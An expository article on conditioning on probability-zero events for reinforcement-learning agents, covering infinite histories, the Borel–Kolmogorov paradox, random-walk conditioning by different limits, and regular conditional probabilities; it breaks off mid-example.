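# Conditioning on infinite histories and on events of probability zero

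## Histories, policies and events of probability zero

To condition on an event is to update all other probabilities on learning that it occurred. Bayes' rule calculates the probability of A given B by dividing the probability that both occur by the probability of B, which is impossible when B has probability zero. This is mostly a minor problem with a finite table of outcomes, since outcomes that never occur can usually be left out. It is more serious for an agent that acts and observes forever, the standard subject of general reinforcement learning (the theory of agents that learn to act well from rewards in an unknown environment). Such an agent has beliefs about infinite sequences of actions and observations, and almost every individual sequence has probability zero. So do many other events one might want to condition on, such as the agent having acted differently.

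Measure theory, the mathematics of size and probability on infinite sets, offers several substitutes for dividing by the probability of the conditioning event. They work on different events, so we first need to describe the events precisely.

### Agents and environments

At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A *history* is a finite sequence of alternating actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, and the empty sequence counts as one. An *infinite history* is an endless sequence of the same form. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) use the word "destiny" for it. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution of an ordinary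 Bayesian agent with a set of evaluators and judges each plan by the worst evaluation it receives.

Two functions define the process. A *policy* π gives, after every history h, the probability π(a | h) of each next action. An *environment* μ gives, after every history and action, the probability μ(o | h, a) of each next observation. Both may depend on the whole history, and both are defined for every history, however unlikely. Neither alone is a probability distribution over histories. As Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*, an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, because it does not specify how the agent will act.

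The infra-Bayesian tutorial has a bird that chooses between three levers, each of which may release seeds. Suppose lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3, whatever happened before. Suppose also that the bird tosses a coin between levers 1 and 2 at the start, and from then on stays with a lever that has just paid and switches to the other of the two when it has not. The history "lever 1, no seeds" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The longer history "lever 1, no seeds, lever 2, seeds" has probability 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, where the factor 1 is the bird's certainty to switch. In general, with hₖ for the first k steps of the history,

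P(hₙ) = π(a₁) μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) μ(o₂ | h₁, a₂) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁) μ(oₙ | hₙ₋₁, aₙ).

Every history that begins with lever 3 has a first factor of 0, and so has probability 0.

### From histories to infinite histories

The product covers histories of any finite length. For an agent that never stops, we also need probabilities for statements about the whole infinite run, such as "the bird presses lever 2 infinitely often". We cannot define these by listing the infinite histories and assigning a probability to each. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that if the agent has at least two possible actions or two possible observations, there are uncountably many infinite histories, which means that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all.

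The way round this is to give probabilities to sets of infinite histories. The basic sets are the *cylinder events*. The cylinder event of a history h is the set of all infinite histories that begin with h, and its probability is P(h), the product above. "The bird starts with lever 1 and gets nothing" is a cylinder event of probability 0.05. More complicated events come out of these by way of a *sigma-algebra*, the collection of events that have probabilities. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual three conditions: the collection contains the whole space; if it contains a set, it also contains the complement; and if it contains countably many sets, it also contains their union. The sigma-algebra for infinite histories is the smallest one that contains all the cylinder events. It is rich enough for nearly any question one can put into words. A single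 infinite history belongs to it, as the intersection of the cylinder events of all its beginnings, and so does the set of infinite histories along which the fraction of seeds tends to one half. (It does not contain every subset, if one accepts the axiom of choice.)

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the probabilities from cylinder events to the whole sigma-algebra in two steps. It first checks that the probabilities are consistent. The cylinder event of h splits into the cylinder events of its one-step continuations, and their probabilities add up to P(h) because π(a | h) μ(o | h, a) sums to 1 over all actions and observations. It then applies Carathéodory's extension theorem, which gives exactly one probability measure on the sigma-algebra that agrees with these probabilities. With finitely many actions and observations, the consistency check is enough for the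 theorem to apply, because a cylinder event never splits into infinitely many smaller ones that do not overlap. When observations range over a continuum, the extension follows from a theorem that Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949.

A policy and an environment jointly induce one measure P on the space of infinite histories.

### Where Bayes' rule divides by zero

Bayes' rule, in its elementary form, is

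P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

If the bird gets no seeds on its first try, how likely is it that it pressed lever 1? The event "no seeds at step one" has probability 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, and the answer is 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth. (The more familiar version of the rule, with P(B | A) P(A) on top, is the same fraction with its numerator written as a product.)

Now let B be a *null event*, one with probability zero under P. "A and B" is a part of B, so it also has probability zero, and the fraction is 0/0. Multiplying the rule out gives P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B). For a null B this becomes x × 0 = 0, where x is P(A | B). Every x between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation, so the rule doesn't determine the conditional probability.

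Philosophers disagree about how much of a defect this is. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. He proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", one kind of which is a genuine possibility with probability zero. Others agree and treat conditional probability as primitive. On their view, as Easwaran describes it in *Conditional Probabilities*, the ratio formula at best happens to agree with conditional probability and at worst gets it wrong. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of extending conditional probability to null conditions and concludes that such probabilities are, for the most part, "more trouble than they are worth". Which side seems right depends a lot on which null events are being considered.

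### The fair coin

In the simplest example, the agent makes no choices and only watches someone toss a fair coin forever, so a history is a string of heads and tails. Any particular string of n tosses has probability 2^−n, which is 1/1,024 for ten tosses and about one in a million for twenty.

Each infinite sequence of tosses, s, has probability zero. It lies inside the cylinder event of its first n tosses, which has probability 2^−n. The probability of s is therefore at most 2^−n for every n, so it must be 0. This holds for "heads for ever" and equally for the most irregular sequence. Yet if the tossing does go on for ever, some sequence occurs even though it had probability zero.

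Every complete sequence can have probability 0 even though the whole space has probability 1, because probabilities add up only over countably many disjoint events and there are uncountably many complete sequences. The example shows that an event of probability zero is not necessarily impossible.

Some philosophers dislike this conclusion and would give every possible outcome a positive probability, even if some of these probabilities must be infinitesimal (greater than zero but smaller than every fraction 1/n). Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this cannot work for the infinitely tossed coin. Let p be the probability that all tosses land heads, and q the probability that all tosses from the second onwards do. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so p = q/2. But both events are endless runs of heads with the same structure, so Williamson sets p = q. Then p = p/2, so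 p is 0 even if infinitesimals are allowed. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, holds that the argument fails and faults the premise that isomorphic events must be equally probable. The dispute is only about infinitesimals, since p must be 0 if probabilities are ordinary real numbers.

Every probability measure on infinite histories, not just the one for fair coins, gives probability 0 to uncountably many of them. At most n infinite histories can have probability 1/n or more, or their total would exceed 1. Going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a countable list of all the infinite histories with positive probability. For example, a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment puts probability 1 on a single infinite history. Since there are uncountably many infinite histories, uncountably many are missing from the list, and these are all null.

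### Four kinds of null event

No single repair works for all null events, because events can come to have probability zero in very different ways.

A *complete infinite history* has probability zero, although each of its finite beginnings may have positive probability. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. After nine heads and one tail, in a given order, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the coin is fair at about 0.025. The rule still gives a definite answer after any finite number of further tosses. But the entire infinite sequence has probability zero whichever coin is used, so conditioning on it gives 0/0. The obvious thing to try is to see whether the answers for the finite beginnings converge as the number of tosses grows.

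With *an exact reading of a continuous sensor*, the first observation already has probability zero. Suppose a thermometer's reading is spread evenly between 20 and 21 degrees. An interval of width w in that range has probability w, so a reading of exactly 20.5 has probability 0, as does every history that contains it, however short or long. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* argues that any agent someone could build will register only a rational approximation of the real-valued reward the environment dispenses, and one can round further to a grid of width ε. Real instruments seem to be limited in the same way. On a grid of 0.01 degrees, "20.50" stands for an interval of probability 0.01, and Bayes' rule works again. Rounding is less helpful for the theory, since anyone who models sensor noise with a bell curve still has exact values in the model, and different ways of shrinking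 an interval or region around a value can produce different answers.

*Statements about the far future* are null for yet another reason. By the strong law of large numbers, the fraction of heads in a fair coin's tosses tends to one half with probability 1. A limit of 0.6 is therefore a null event, though uncountably many sequences have that limit. No finite history can establish the limit or rule it out. A thousand heads at the start are compatible with a limit of 0.6 or one half, because their contribution to the average fades as the tosses go on. After any finite history, the fair-coin measure still assigns probability zero to a limit of 0.6. The agent's growing record therefore doesn't approximate this event, as it does a complete infinite history. One could instead condition on a nearby event, such as between 59 and 61 per cent of the first n tosses landing heads. This has positive probability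 for suitable n, but it is a different event, and somebody has to choose the margin and how n grows.

*Finite histories that the policy or the model rules out* also have probability 0. A single factor of 0 in the product is enough, and it can come from either function. The bird's policy assigns 0 to lever 3. The infra-Bayesian tutorial uses an example from Marcus Hutter in which the environment supplies the 0. If the agent's first move is left, it is in heaven forever, and if it is right, it is in hell forever. An agent might give this environment probability 0.4 and its mirror image 0.6. If it goes left and finds heaven, Bayes' rule gives the original environment probability 0.4/0.4 = 1. If the next observation is then hell, which both environments had ruled out, their weights become 0/0 and the agent has no prediction about anything that follows.

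No sequence of better and better approximations within the model leads to such a history, because its cylinder event and every part of that event have probability zero. Coletti and Scozzafava, who work on probability assessments over arbitrary families of events, maintain that handling zero probabilities is crucial even when the family is finite, because requiring every possible event to have positive probability drastically restricts the assessments one may make.

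### Why the agent needs the actions it does not take

Events of probability zero can reasonably be ignored when predicting what an agent will see, because they do not happen. Theorems about learning agents typically hold "almost surely", meaning outside a set of infinite histories of probability zero, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* notes that in practice the interaction does not produce these exceptions.

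It is not good enough for choosing. To decide between actions the agent compares what would follow each of them, and those it then rejects are exactly the ones whose consequences have probability zero. Definitions from the same work make the problem visible. The value of taking action a after history h is the expected return (the total of future rewards, suitably weighted) given that h and then a occurred. As a ratio this is

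Q(h, a) = E[return, counted only where h and then a occur] / P(h and then a),

and the denominator equals π(a | h) × P(h). The agent's own probability of taking the action sits under the line. Consider a bird that always presses lever 1, and count a return of 1 if the next press yields seeds. The value of lever 1 comes out as 0.9/1 = 0.9. The value of lever 3 comes out as 0/0, so the bird cannot conclude from P that lever 1 is better.

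This can happen with optimal policies too. The infra-Bayesian tutorial proves that, with finitely many actions and observations and discounted losses, some optimal policy is deterministic. An agent that follows it gives probability zero to every action but one at each history it reaches. Leike describes the corresponding difficulty for learning: an agent that learns well comes to predict the value of its own policy, but generally not the value of the actions it does not take, because it receives no evidence about them. It needs those values to be confident that its policy is the best one.

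In the bird's case the missing number exists. It is 0.3, and the environment μ includes it whether or not the bird ever presses lever 3. P loses this number when the policy gives lever 3 probability zero, because P is obtained by multiplying the policy's probabilities by those in μ. If the number were 0.99 instead, lever 3 would be the best of the three, but P for the bird that always presses lever 1 would be exactly the same.

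## Conditioning by limits, and why the limit chosen matters

The simplest repair keeps Bayes' rule and applies it to events slightly larger than the null event B. Choose events B₁ ⊃ B₂ ⊃ B₃ ⊃ …, each with positive probability, that shrink until only B is left, and define

P(A | B) = lim P(A | Bₙ) as n → ∞.

Sometimes the limit is the same whichever intervals we use. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads, X, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want the probability of heads given that X is exactly 0.3. Given only that X lies between 0.29 and 0.31, the probability of heads is the average of X over that interval, which is 0.30. The average over any interval around 0.3 lies between the interval's ends, so it approaches 0.3 as the interval shrinks to that point.

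In general, the choice of limit matters. According to *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026), different heuristic arguments for the value of P(A | B) lead to different values when B is null. The standard example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which Émile Borel formulated in 1909 and Andrei Kolmogorov discussed in his 1933 book that based probability on measure theory.

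### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

You pick a point at random on the surface of a globe, so that the probability of it falling in a region is that region's share of the total area. You then learn that the point lies on the great circle (a circle that cuts the globe in half) that runs through Greenwich and both poles. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

The circle has no area, so we need to thicken it. One way is to include every point whose longitude is within ε of the circle's. This gives two thin wedges, like the peel on segments of an orange, which are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles. Their width at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, so most of their area is at low latitudes. The latitude has density (cos φ)/2, as Datta (2026) calculates for a fixed longitude, so the probability of being within 30 degrees of the equator is sin 30°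 = 1/2.

The other way is to include every point within a distance δ of the circle. This strip has the same width all the way round, so in the limit the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. 120 of the circle's 360 degrees are within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability is 1/3.

Narrowing the wedges or the strip does not make the two answers agree. Datta points out that a rotation of the sphere turns the equator into a meridian, so we cannot say that the strip suits equators and the wedges suit meridians.

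### Almost any answer is available

The sphere's curvature has little to do with why the choice of limit matters. Suppose X and Y are independent and uniform on (0, 1), and we condition on the null event X = Y, which is the diagonal of the unit square.

If we approach the event X = Y through |X − Y| < ε, then for a given x (not too near 0 or 1) Y can fall anywhere in an interval of length 2ε. Because this length doesn't depend on x, X is uniform in the limit, with mean 1/2.

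If we approach it through 1 − ε < Y/X < 1 + ε, then Y has to lie between x(1 − ε) and x(1 + ε), an interval of length 2εx. With ε = 0.01 the interval has length 0.018 at x = 0.9 and only 0.002 at x = 0.1. Large values of x now leave Y more room, and the density of X is proportional to x. Since it has to integrate to 1, it is 2x, and the mean is

∫ x · 2x dx = 2/3, with the integral taken from 0 to 1.

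The probability that X is below 1/2 falls from 1/2 to 1/4, even though "the difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" describe the same points of the square.

We can also approach the diagonal through |X − Y| < ε w(X), where w is any positive continuous function on [0, 1]. The interval for Y now has length 2ε w(x), so the limiting density of X is w(x) divided by the integral of w. If w has a tall peak at 0.3, X is very probably close to 0.3. The prior and the event X = Y therefore barely constrain the conditional distribution of X by themselves.

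Two approximations can give different answers even when both look like standard practice. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) takes an example from Proschan and Presnell in which X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, and uses the textbook formula for densities to condition on X₁ = X₂. If the event is written as X₁ − X₂ = 0, X₁ has density exp(−x²)/√π, which is highest at 0. If it is written as X₁/X₂ = 1, X₁ has density |x| exp(−x²), which is 0 at x = 0.

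### A walk that never reaches zero

Conditioning on an infinite history also depends on the limit chosen, even though histories have no latitude or longitude and, with finitely many possible observations, every finite history has an ordinary probability.

Suppose the bird has a store of seeds whose size it can't control. Each day the store grows by one seed with probability 1/3 and shrinks by one with probability 2/3. The store loses a third of a seed a day on average, so with probability 1 it eventually runs out. "The store never runs out" is a null event that contains uncountably many infinite histories. If the store has two seeds today, how likely is it to grow tomorrow, given that it never runs out?

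For any approximating event of positive probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(up | event) = 1/3 × P(event, once the store has k + 1 seeds) / P(event, while it has k).

So we only need to know how the probability of the event depends on the size of the store. We can approximate "never runs out" by requiring that the store reach a large size before it runs out, or that it last a long time.

**Reaching a great height.** Let the approximating event be that the store does not run out before it has reached N seeds, and let u(k) be its probability when the store has k. (The store could also stay between 0 and N for ever, which counts as success but has probability zero.) Looking one day ahead,

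u(k) = 1/3 u(k + 1) + 2/3 u(k − 1), with u(0) = 0 and u(N) = 1.

Rearranging gives u(k + 1) − u(k) = 2 × (u(k) − u(k − 1)), so each increment is twice the one before. The increments are in the ratio 1, 2, 4 and so on, they add up to 2ᵏ − 1, and hence u(k) = (2ᵏ − 1)/(2ᴺ − 1). In Bayes' rule the denominator 2ᴺ − 1 cancels:

P(up at height k) = 1/3 × (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(2ᵏ − 1).

This answer is the same for every N above k, so it is also the limit. At height 2 it is 1/3 × 7/3 = 7/9, and it tends to 2/3 as the height grows. A large store that satisfies the condition therefore behaves as if the probabilities of growing and shrinking were swapped.

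This calculation is an instance of *Doob's h-transform*, which multiplies the probability of each step by h(new height)/h(old height). The function h must satisfy the same one-day-ahead equation as u and be 0 where the walk must not go. Because h satisfies that equation, the new probabilities add up to 1. Here h(k) = 2ᵏ − 1.

**Lasting a long time.** Now let the approximating event be that the store has not run out by day n. Starting from two seeds with n = 2, the store runs out only if there are two losses in a row, which has probability 4/9, so it survives with probability 5/9. Histories that start with a gain contribute 3/9 of that 5/9, so the probability of a gain tomorrow, given survival, is 3/5. The same calculation gives 19/29, about 0.66, for n = 4 and 123/181, about 0.68, for n = 6.

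To find the limit, compare histories that begin at height k and end at height j after n days. They all contain the same number of gains and the same number of losses, so each has the same probability, (√2/3)ⁿ × 2^((k−j)/2). For large n, the number of them that avoid 0 is close to k × j times a factor that depends only on n. (This comes from the reflection principle, which counts the paths that touch 0 by flipping the part before the first touch.) Summing over the final heights j leaves a survival probability proportional to k × 2^(k/2). After tomorrow's step the same number of days remains whichever way it goes, so the constants drop out when we compare

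up: 1/3 × (k + 1) × 2^((k+1)/2) with down: 2/3 × (k − 1) × 2^((k−1)/2).

The two are in the ratio (k + 1) to (k − 1), and therefore

P(up at height k) = (k + 1)/(2k).

This is 3/4 at height 2 and tends to 1/2 as the height grows. The conditioned process is again an h-transform, with h(k) = k × 2^(k/2), but it also needs rescaling by a constant because the chance of survival shrinks by a steady factor each day.

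| Seeds in store | Up-probability, from reaching N | Up-probability, from surviving to day n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 4 | 31/45 ≈ 0.69 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| 10 | ≈ 0.67 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| very many | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The gap at height 2 is small, but it leads to very different long-run predictions for a store that never runs out. Under the height limit, the store gains about a third of a seed a day in the long run, so it holds roughly 300 seeds after 900 days. Under the survival limit, it grows only on the order of the square root of time and typically holds about 50 seeds after 900 days.

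The two limits differ because a store can survive for n days without being large. Among the histories that last until day n, those that stay low are much more probable than those that climb, since each extra net gain makes a history less probable. Requiring the store to reach N excludes the histories that stay low. The survival limit also doesn't depend on the value 1/3, since any downward bias gives the same (k + 1)/(2k).

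With a fair walk the disagreement disappears. The probability of reaching N before 0 is then k/N, so h(k) = k, and the height limit is 1/2 × (k + 1)/k, the same as the survival limit. More generally, *On Conditioning a Random Walk to Stay Nonnegative* (Bertoin and Doney, 1994) proves that the two kinds of conditioning converge to the same law for walks that oscillate, meaning that they keep reaching new highs and new lows forever. It also shows, under assumptions about how likely large upward steps are, that the two can converge to different laws for walks that drift to minus infinity. So the choice of limit doesn't matter for some classes of histories, but this has to be proved for each class.

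### When the limit loses the event

Even with an agreed sequence of approximations, the limit cannot safely be used for every event. In the lecture notes *Probability for mathematicians* (2013), Boris Tsirelson conditions a fair walk on the event B that it stays above −10 for ever, by conditioning on the event Bₙ that it does so up to time n and letting n grow. The probability of a step up from height k is then (k + 11)/(2k + 20), which matches the table's (k + 1)/(2k) if k is measured from the barrier. Tsirelson warns against taking the limit of P(A | Bₙ) as P(A | B) for every event A. Since B has probability zero, P(B | Bₙ) = 0 for every n, so the limit gives P(B | B) = 0, which would mean that a walk conditioned never to reach the barrier is certain to reach it.

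In the seed example, the limits of the conditional probabilities do not form a probability measure. The probability that the store runs out on day 5, given survival to day n, is 0 once n is at least 5, so its limit is 0. The limit is also 0 for any other single day. But the probability that the store runs out on some day is 1 for every n, so its limit is 1. Countable additivity would require that limit to equal the sum of the limits for the individual days, which is 0.

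In this case, we can avoid the problem by taking limits only for cylinder events and using Carathéodory's theorem to extend them to the remaining events, as we did with the original probabilities. The resulting measure is that of a walk that goes up from height k with probability (k + 1)/(2k). This walk always goes up from height 1, so it never reaches 0, and B has probability 1, as it should.

For other events, no such fix is available. Tsirelson's next example is a fair walk conditioned on the event B that it tends to plus infinity, which has probability zero. Like the limiting fraction of heads, B does not depend on any finite beginning, so conditioning on it should leave the probabilities of all cylinder events unchanged. Those probabilities determine the whole measure, so the result is the original measure, which gives B probability 0.

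A third example has no candidate answer. Let X be uniform on (0, 1) and condition on X being rational. If we bend the interval into a circle, rotating it by a rational fraction of a full turn preserves the uniform distribution and carries rational points to rational points, so by symmetry all the rational points should be equally probable. Their probabilities must sum to 1, but there are countably many of them, so the sum is 0 if each has probability 0 and infinite if each has the same positive probability. This is also a problem about histories, because the binary digits of X are an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, and X is rational exactly when the sequence eventually repeats the same block forever.

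Even if a limit exists, its distribution may be unknown. One example is a random walk on a square grid conditioned never to visit the same point twice, which is again a limit of survival events. According to *Probability for mathematicians*, nobody knew the joint distribution of even the first two moves, assuming the limit exists. Tsirelson concludes that no single theory of conditioning covers all the cases where conditioning makes sense. One theory does cover conditioning on the value of a random variable, and the standard reply to the paradox uses it.

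### Is it a paradox?

Kolmogorov replied that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is inadmissible. We can ask for the distribution on a meridian only if we treat it as one member of a family that divides up the entire sphere, such as all the meridians through the same two poles. The conditional probabilities are then defined relative to that family (formally, relative to a sigma-algebra of events), and they must average to the original distribution on the sphere.

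In *The Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox and conditional expectations*, Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei build on this to argue that there is no paradox. The great circle through Greenwich belongs both to the family of meridians and to the family of circles parallel to it. They show that no isomorphism maps one family's algebra of events to the other's. The cosine density and the uniform density are therefore "answers to different questions", rather than answers to the same question in different coordinates.

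They also argue that both answers are intuitively correct, by considering ways to generate random points on a sphere. A machine that places points uniformly along each parallel circle, and chooses the circles in proportion to their length, covers the sphere evenly. A machine that places points along meridians has to use the cosine density to cover it evenly. If it placed them uniformly, only a third of the points would land within 30 degrees of the equator, where half of the area is, and too many would land near the poles. They attribute the preference for the uniform answer to the symmetry and geometry of the circle, which are not part of probability theory.

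When B has positive probability, P(A | B) depends only on A, B and P, not on what family we think of B as belonging to. It is natural to expect the same of null events: if all I have learned is that the point is on this circle, there should be one thing to believe about where on the circle it is. Gyenis and colleagues give up that intuition. On their account, "given that the point is on this circle" is an incomplete condition until someone says what the alternatives were. Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, accepts the same relativity and tries to make it less strange. He compares the paradox to Frege's puzzles about identity, in which a person can rationally believe something of the morning star and doubt it of the evening star although both are Venus. Similarly, how an agent represents an event can make a rational difference to the agent's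 probabilities.

That seems right for a device that measures longitude, because when it reports "longitude 0" there is a definite set of other reports it could have given. It is less satisfying when no such device is involved.

There is also a technical objection, raised by Wacker, that probabilities relative to a family are fixed only up to events of probability zero, so we can change them arbitrarily on any single null member. In his example, X is uniform on [0, 1] and the family has two members, {0} and (0, 1]. On (0, 1] the conditional expectation of a function f has to be its ordinary average. On {0} it can be any constant C, because an event of probability zero contributes nothing to the average. Setting C = f(0) for each function is consistent. Wacker argues that no choice of C is, but his argument uses the same C for every function. The choice of C is still arbitrary, however. Gyenis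 and colleagues get definite answers because they select what they call the canonical version, in which a single formula covers all the circles, and they acknowledge that the theory alone determines the result only up to measure zero.

Kolmogorov's averaging requirement helps less with the store of seeds than with the sphere. The natural family of events containing "never runs out" groups histories by the day the store runs out, which, starting from two seeds, is day 2, day 4, and so on, or never. Every member except "never" has positive probability, so the requirement settles the cases Bayes' rule already handled and leaves the one null case completely open, as in Wacker's example. On the sphere, where every meridian is null, the requirement at least rules out the uniform density as the answer for all meridians at once. For the seeds, it rules out neither 7/9 nor 3/4.

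The prior alone is not enough, and Trésor and Lukashchuk propose adding a distance between outcomes. The modeller specifies this distance along with the prior, and the conditional distribution is a limit of distributions that concentrate increasingly closely around the null event, as measured by that distance. With the ordinary distance on a plane, conditioning on X = Y gives the same answer as conditioning on the difference X − Y being zero. They treat the distance as a modelling choice and want it stated explicitly so that data can count against it. In a controlled experiment where they knew the geometry of the measurement, an analysis that ignored this geometry could give badly calibrated probabilities.

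A common distance between infinite histories treats two as close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. The histories within a given small distance of "never runs out" are exactly those in which the store has survived up to some day n, so this distance favours the survival limit and the value 3/4. It does not help with the event that the walk tends to infinity, because any finite beginning can be continued into a walk that does, which puts every infinite history at distance zero from the event. Trésor and Lukashchuk's definition excludes such events by requiring a closed set, one that contains every point at distance zero from it.

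## Regular conditional probabilities and the disintegration theorem

Kolmogorov used the averaging requirement to define conditional probability as a function that gives the probability of A for each possible value of an observation, whereas Bayes' rule gives a single number for one event B.

### Conditioning on an observation

Suppose someone sees whether the bird that tosses a coin between levers 1 and 2 gets seeds on its first try, but not which lever it pressed. Bayes' rule gave lever 1 a probability of 1/6 after no seeds, and after seeds it gives 0.45/0.70 = 9/14. Weighting the two answers by the probabilities of the two observations gives

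0.70 × 9/14 + 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5,

which is the probability of lever 1 before anyone looked.

For the general definition, let T be the observation, a function that assigns a value to every outcome, and let P_T be the distribution of that value. A conditional probability of A given T is any measurable function h that satisfies

P(A and T ∈ B) = ∫ h(t) P_T(dt), with the integral taken over B,

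for every measurable set B of values. (A function is measurable if the set of points where it lies below any given number is an event that has a probability.) If a single value t has positive probability, we can take B = {t}, and the equation becomes Bayes' rule. If every single value is null, the equation still constrains h, because its averages over larger sets of values have to come out right.

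The formal definition refers only to the sigma-algebra that T generates, the collection of all events of the form "T falls in B". Temperature in Fahrenheit generates the same collection as temperature in Celsius, so both give the same conditional probabilities. *Conditional expectation*, written E[X | T], is defined in the same way, with a numerical quantity X in place of an event. It is a function of T whose average over any set B equals the expectation of X counted only where T falls in B.

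Such a function always exists, by the Radon–Nikodym theorem. Fix the event A and let ν(B) be the probability that A occurs and T falls in B. Then ν is a finite measure on the values of T, and ν(B) never exceeds P_T(B), so ν is zero wherever P_T is zero. The theorem therefore gives ν a density h with respect to P_T.

Boeken's *Notes on conditional expectations and distributions* (2023) contains a different existence proof that uses least squares. Among all guesses of a quantity based on the observation alone, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error. If the quantity is 1 when the bird pressed lever 1 and 0 when it did not, the best guesses are 9/14 after seeds and 1/6 after no seeds. Geometrically, the best guess is the projection of the quantity onto the space of functions of T, and projections of this kind always exist. The argument requires the quantity to have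 a finite expected square, but an approximation extends it to every quantity with a finite expectation.

Both proofs avoid dividing by the probability of a single value and require no assumptions about the space of outcomes, but they handle only one event, or one quantity, at a time.

### One null set for every event

Changing h on a set of values that has probability zero changes none of the integrals, so the new function also satisfies the definition. Any function that satisfies it is called a *version* of the conditional probability. For a single event, the choice of version hardly matters. But an agent that has just seen t wants a probability distribution over everything it is still uncertain about, which requires choosing a version for every event.

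Careless choices of versions can produce conditional probabilities that fail to form a probability distribution at almost every observed value. Let S and T be independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Since T carries no information about S, the natural conditional probability of S ≤ c given T = t is c for every t. For each c, however, we are free to use the version that equals 0 at t = c and c at every other t, because it differs from the natural one only at a single value, which has probability zero. At T = 0.5, these versions give the event S ≤ 0.4 conditional probability 0.4, but give the event S ≤ 0.5, which contains it, conditional probability 0. The same contradiction occurs at every t above 0, so these versions form a probability distribution only at t = 0.

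Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as disintegration*, call this an accounting problem. A countable union of null sets is null, but there are usually uncountably many events, and the union of their null sets may not be null. Countable additivity of the conditional probabilities makes the problem worse, because it holds for each sequence of disjoint events only outside a null set that depends on the sequence, and there are even more sequences than events.

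### Regular conditional probabilities

A *regular conditional probability* is a choice of versions that avoids the problem. It is a kernel K that assigns to every value t a distribution K_t, such that

- K_t is a genuine probability distribution for every t,
- K_t(A) is a measurable function of t for every event A, and
- the average of K_t(A) over any set B of values, weighted by P_T, is P(A and T ∈ B).

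Kernels need not come from conditioning. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives the example of weather that is good tomorrow with probability 0.8 if it is good today and 0.4 if it is bad today. An agent's policy and its environment are also kernels. The measurability condition holds in these cases because there are only countably many finite histories and each one is an event by itself.

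A regular conditional probability exists whenever the space of outcomes is *standard Borel*, which means that a one-to-one map, measurable in both directions, matches its points with those of a Borel subset of the real line. (The Borel sets are the sigma-algebra that the intervals generate.) The space of infinite histories is standard Borel if there are finitely many actions and observations. For example, a sequence of coin tosses can be read as the base-3 digits of a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for heads and 2 for tails. Different sequences then give different numbers, which would not always be true in binary, where 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number.

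This matching reduces the problem to conditional distributions on the real line, where a distribution is fully described by its distribution function, which gives the probability of being at or below y for each y. The proof starts with rational values of y only. Hirata (2023), in *Disintegration Theorem*, gives the full proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each logical step.

For each rational r, choose any version φ(t, r) of the probability that the outcome is at most r, given T = t. If r < s, then φ(t, r) ≤ φ(t, s) except on a null set of t, since otherwise, averaged over the t where the inequality fails, the probability of an outcome at most r would exceed that of an outcome at most s. There are only countably many pairs of rationals, so all these inequalities hold outside a single null set. Similarly, outside a null set, φ(t, r + 1/n) tends to φ(t, r) as n grows for every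 rational r, and φ(t, r) tends to 0 as r goes to minus infinity and to 1 as r goes to plus infinity. Let N be the union of these null sets, which is also null.

For t outside N, we define F(t, y) for every real y as the greatest lower bound of φ(t, r) over the rationals r ≥ y. F rises from 0 to 1 and is continuous from the right, so it is the distribution function of exactly one probability distribution on the line. For t in N, any fixed distribution will do, and Hirata uses the one that puts all its probability on 0. The averages are correct for the half-lines that end at a rational number, and the collection of sets for which they are correct is closed under complements and countable disjoint unions. This is enough to make them correct for every Borel set.

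Even with the badly chosen versions for S and T, the construction gives the correct distribution at almost every t. With c restricted to the rationals, the versions are wrong only at rational values of t, which form a null set. At every irrational t, φ(t, r) = r, so the construction returns the uniform distribution, as it should. At t = 0.5, the probabilities do not always increase with r, so it returns the distribution concentrated on 0, which is a valid probability distribution but an unreasonable belief about S.

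### A space where no regular version exists

Boeken points out that on an arbitrary measurable space the conditional probabilities may fail to be countably additive. The classical example adds one set that is not Lebesgue measurable to the Borel subsets of [0, 1].

The axiom of choice lets us construct a subset M of [0, 1] with outer measure 1 and inner measure 0, which means that every Borel set containing M has length 1 and every Borel set inside M has length 0. The complement of M has the same two properties. M therefore has no defined length, and we can choose a value to assign to it.

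Enlarge the Borel sigma-algebra just enough to include M. Every event in the enlarged collection agrees with some Borel set B inside M and with some Borel set C outside M. Give it the probability

½ × length(B) + ½ × length(C).

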